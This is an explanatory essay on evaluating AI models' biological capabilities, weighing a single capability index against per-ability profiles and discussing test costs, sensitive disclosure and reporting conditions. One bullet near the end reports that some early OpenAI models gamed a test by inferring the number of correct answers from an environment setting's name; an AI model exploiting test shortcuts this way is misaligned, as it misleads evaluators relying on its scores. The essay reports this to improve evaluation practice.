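One number is easiest to justify for tracking change over time. Anthropic uses its index to check whether AI progress is speeding up, as part of its assessment of automated AI research. An index is useful for this because errors in individual tests partly cancel out. If four independent tests each have a standard error of 5 points, their average has a standard error of 2.5. For the same reason, an index would suit an early warning system in biology, where a government might require closer testing of any model whose index rises above an agreed level.

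An index is also harder to read selectively. SecureBio's tests of Astra, which OpenAI published in the system card, included these results:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| World Class Bio | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| ReproBAIT, share of published performance reached | 83% | 69% |

Someone could quote Astra's ReproBAIT score to advertise it, or its World Class Bio score to make it look harmless. If the evaluator fixes the tests and their weights before seeing any scores, nobody can choose a convenient result afterwards. The index still needs updating, because many of the biology tasks that Ellison and colleagues analysed no longer distinguish between models.

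But the index isn't enough for OpenAI to decide what to do about Astra. Based on the table, Astra seems better than GPT-5.6 Sol at building biological software but no better at answering questions. If that is correct, extra safeguards belong on long agent sessions, whereas stricter filters on factual questions would address an ability that hasn't grown.

Some existing safeguards target one ability. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic withholds protein design and some other research biology from general users of its most capable model. Separate scores also help developers decide what to train. If Anthropic is right about Opus 5's protein project, the model needs to learn when to stop checking its work, which more biology textbooks wouldn't teach it.

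An evaluator can use a single index to choose which models need closer study, then use each model's profile to decide how to respond. The index can stay flat while a dangerous ability grows, so the evaluator also needs a separate alert for any ability that would be dangerous by itself.

### What a profile costs

Scoring each ability separately takes more tasks. If an evaluator divides 400 tasks equally among four abilities, each ability's score has twice the standard error of the overall score. Measuring each ability as precisely as the overall score would take 1,600 tasks.

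Tests with people cost even more. Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to obtain dangerous help) and no uplift trials for Opus 5, because it judged that the model's capabilities didn't go beyond those of Mythos 5. A developer that skips tests for this reason is using a single ranking of models to decide which parts of the profile to measure.

Publishing a detailed profile could also help people who want to cause harm, since it would show them which model to use for each step and which gaps to fill. ABLE, one of SecureBio's newer evaluations, tests whether agents can use specialised biological models for dangerous work. SecureBio keeps it for independent assessments and does not license it openly. A developer could publish broad levels for each ability and give the exact scores and tasks to governments or outside assessors. The public would then have to trust those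 assessors, so their independence matters.

### What evaluators should disclose

A published score may be impossible to interpret without the test conditions. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* warns policymakers that the meaning of a result depends on how evaluators define, design, run, score and document the test, and that they often leave these choices implicit or document them poorly.

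OpenAI and Anthropic both use versions of a test from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, in which a model predicts which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Anthropic requires a model to do better than a simple use of ESM-2, an AI model of proteins, without any labelled examples, and Opus 5 passed. OpenAI supplies 5,000 labelled examples and requires a correlation of 0.600 between predicted and true rankings. Astra fell short at 0.528, though this was well above the 0.288 that OpenAI reports for ESM-2. Because the two companies set different thresholds, these results don't show that Opus 5 is better at the task than Astra.

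Recommendations and examples from other evaluations suggest what else to report:

- Refusals: Lee and colleagues discuss refusals and blocked requests separately from accuracy. SecureBio, which excluded refusals in its own run, scored Astra at 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, between OpenAI's two figures.
- Resources: *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that people had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model on one design task. It asks Anthropic to show how scores change with more computing, or else justify the limit.
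- Users: *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for people with different levels of expertise, because a novice and a specialist need different help.
- Shortcuts: OpenAI found from transcripts that some early versions of its models had learned how many correct answers each question had from the name of a setting in the test environment. It reported this flaw when it retired the test.
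- Judges: A reader needs to know how many experts contributed to a decision and what they assessed, especially when their judgement overrides the automated scores.

Some of this information is too sensitive to publish. The review of Mythos 5.1 proposes giving all the private evidence behind a decision to an outside assessor, who could then publish conclusions about the risk. SecureBio has done this for one of Anthropic's risk reports, but the review found no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had done it for Mythos 5.1's biological and chemical risks.
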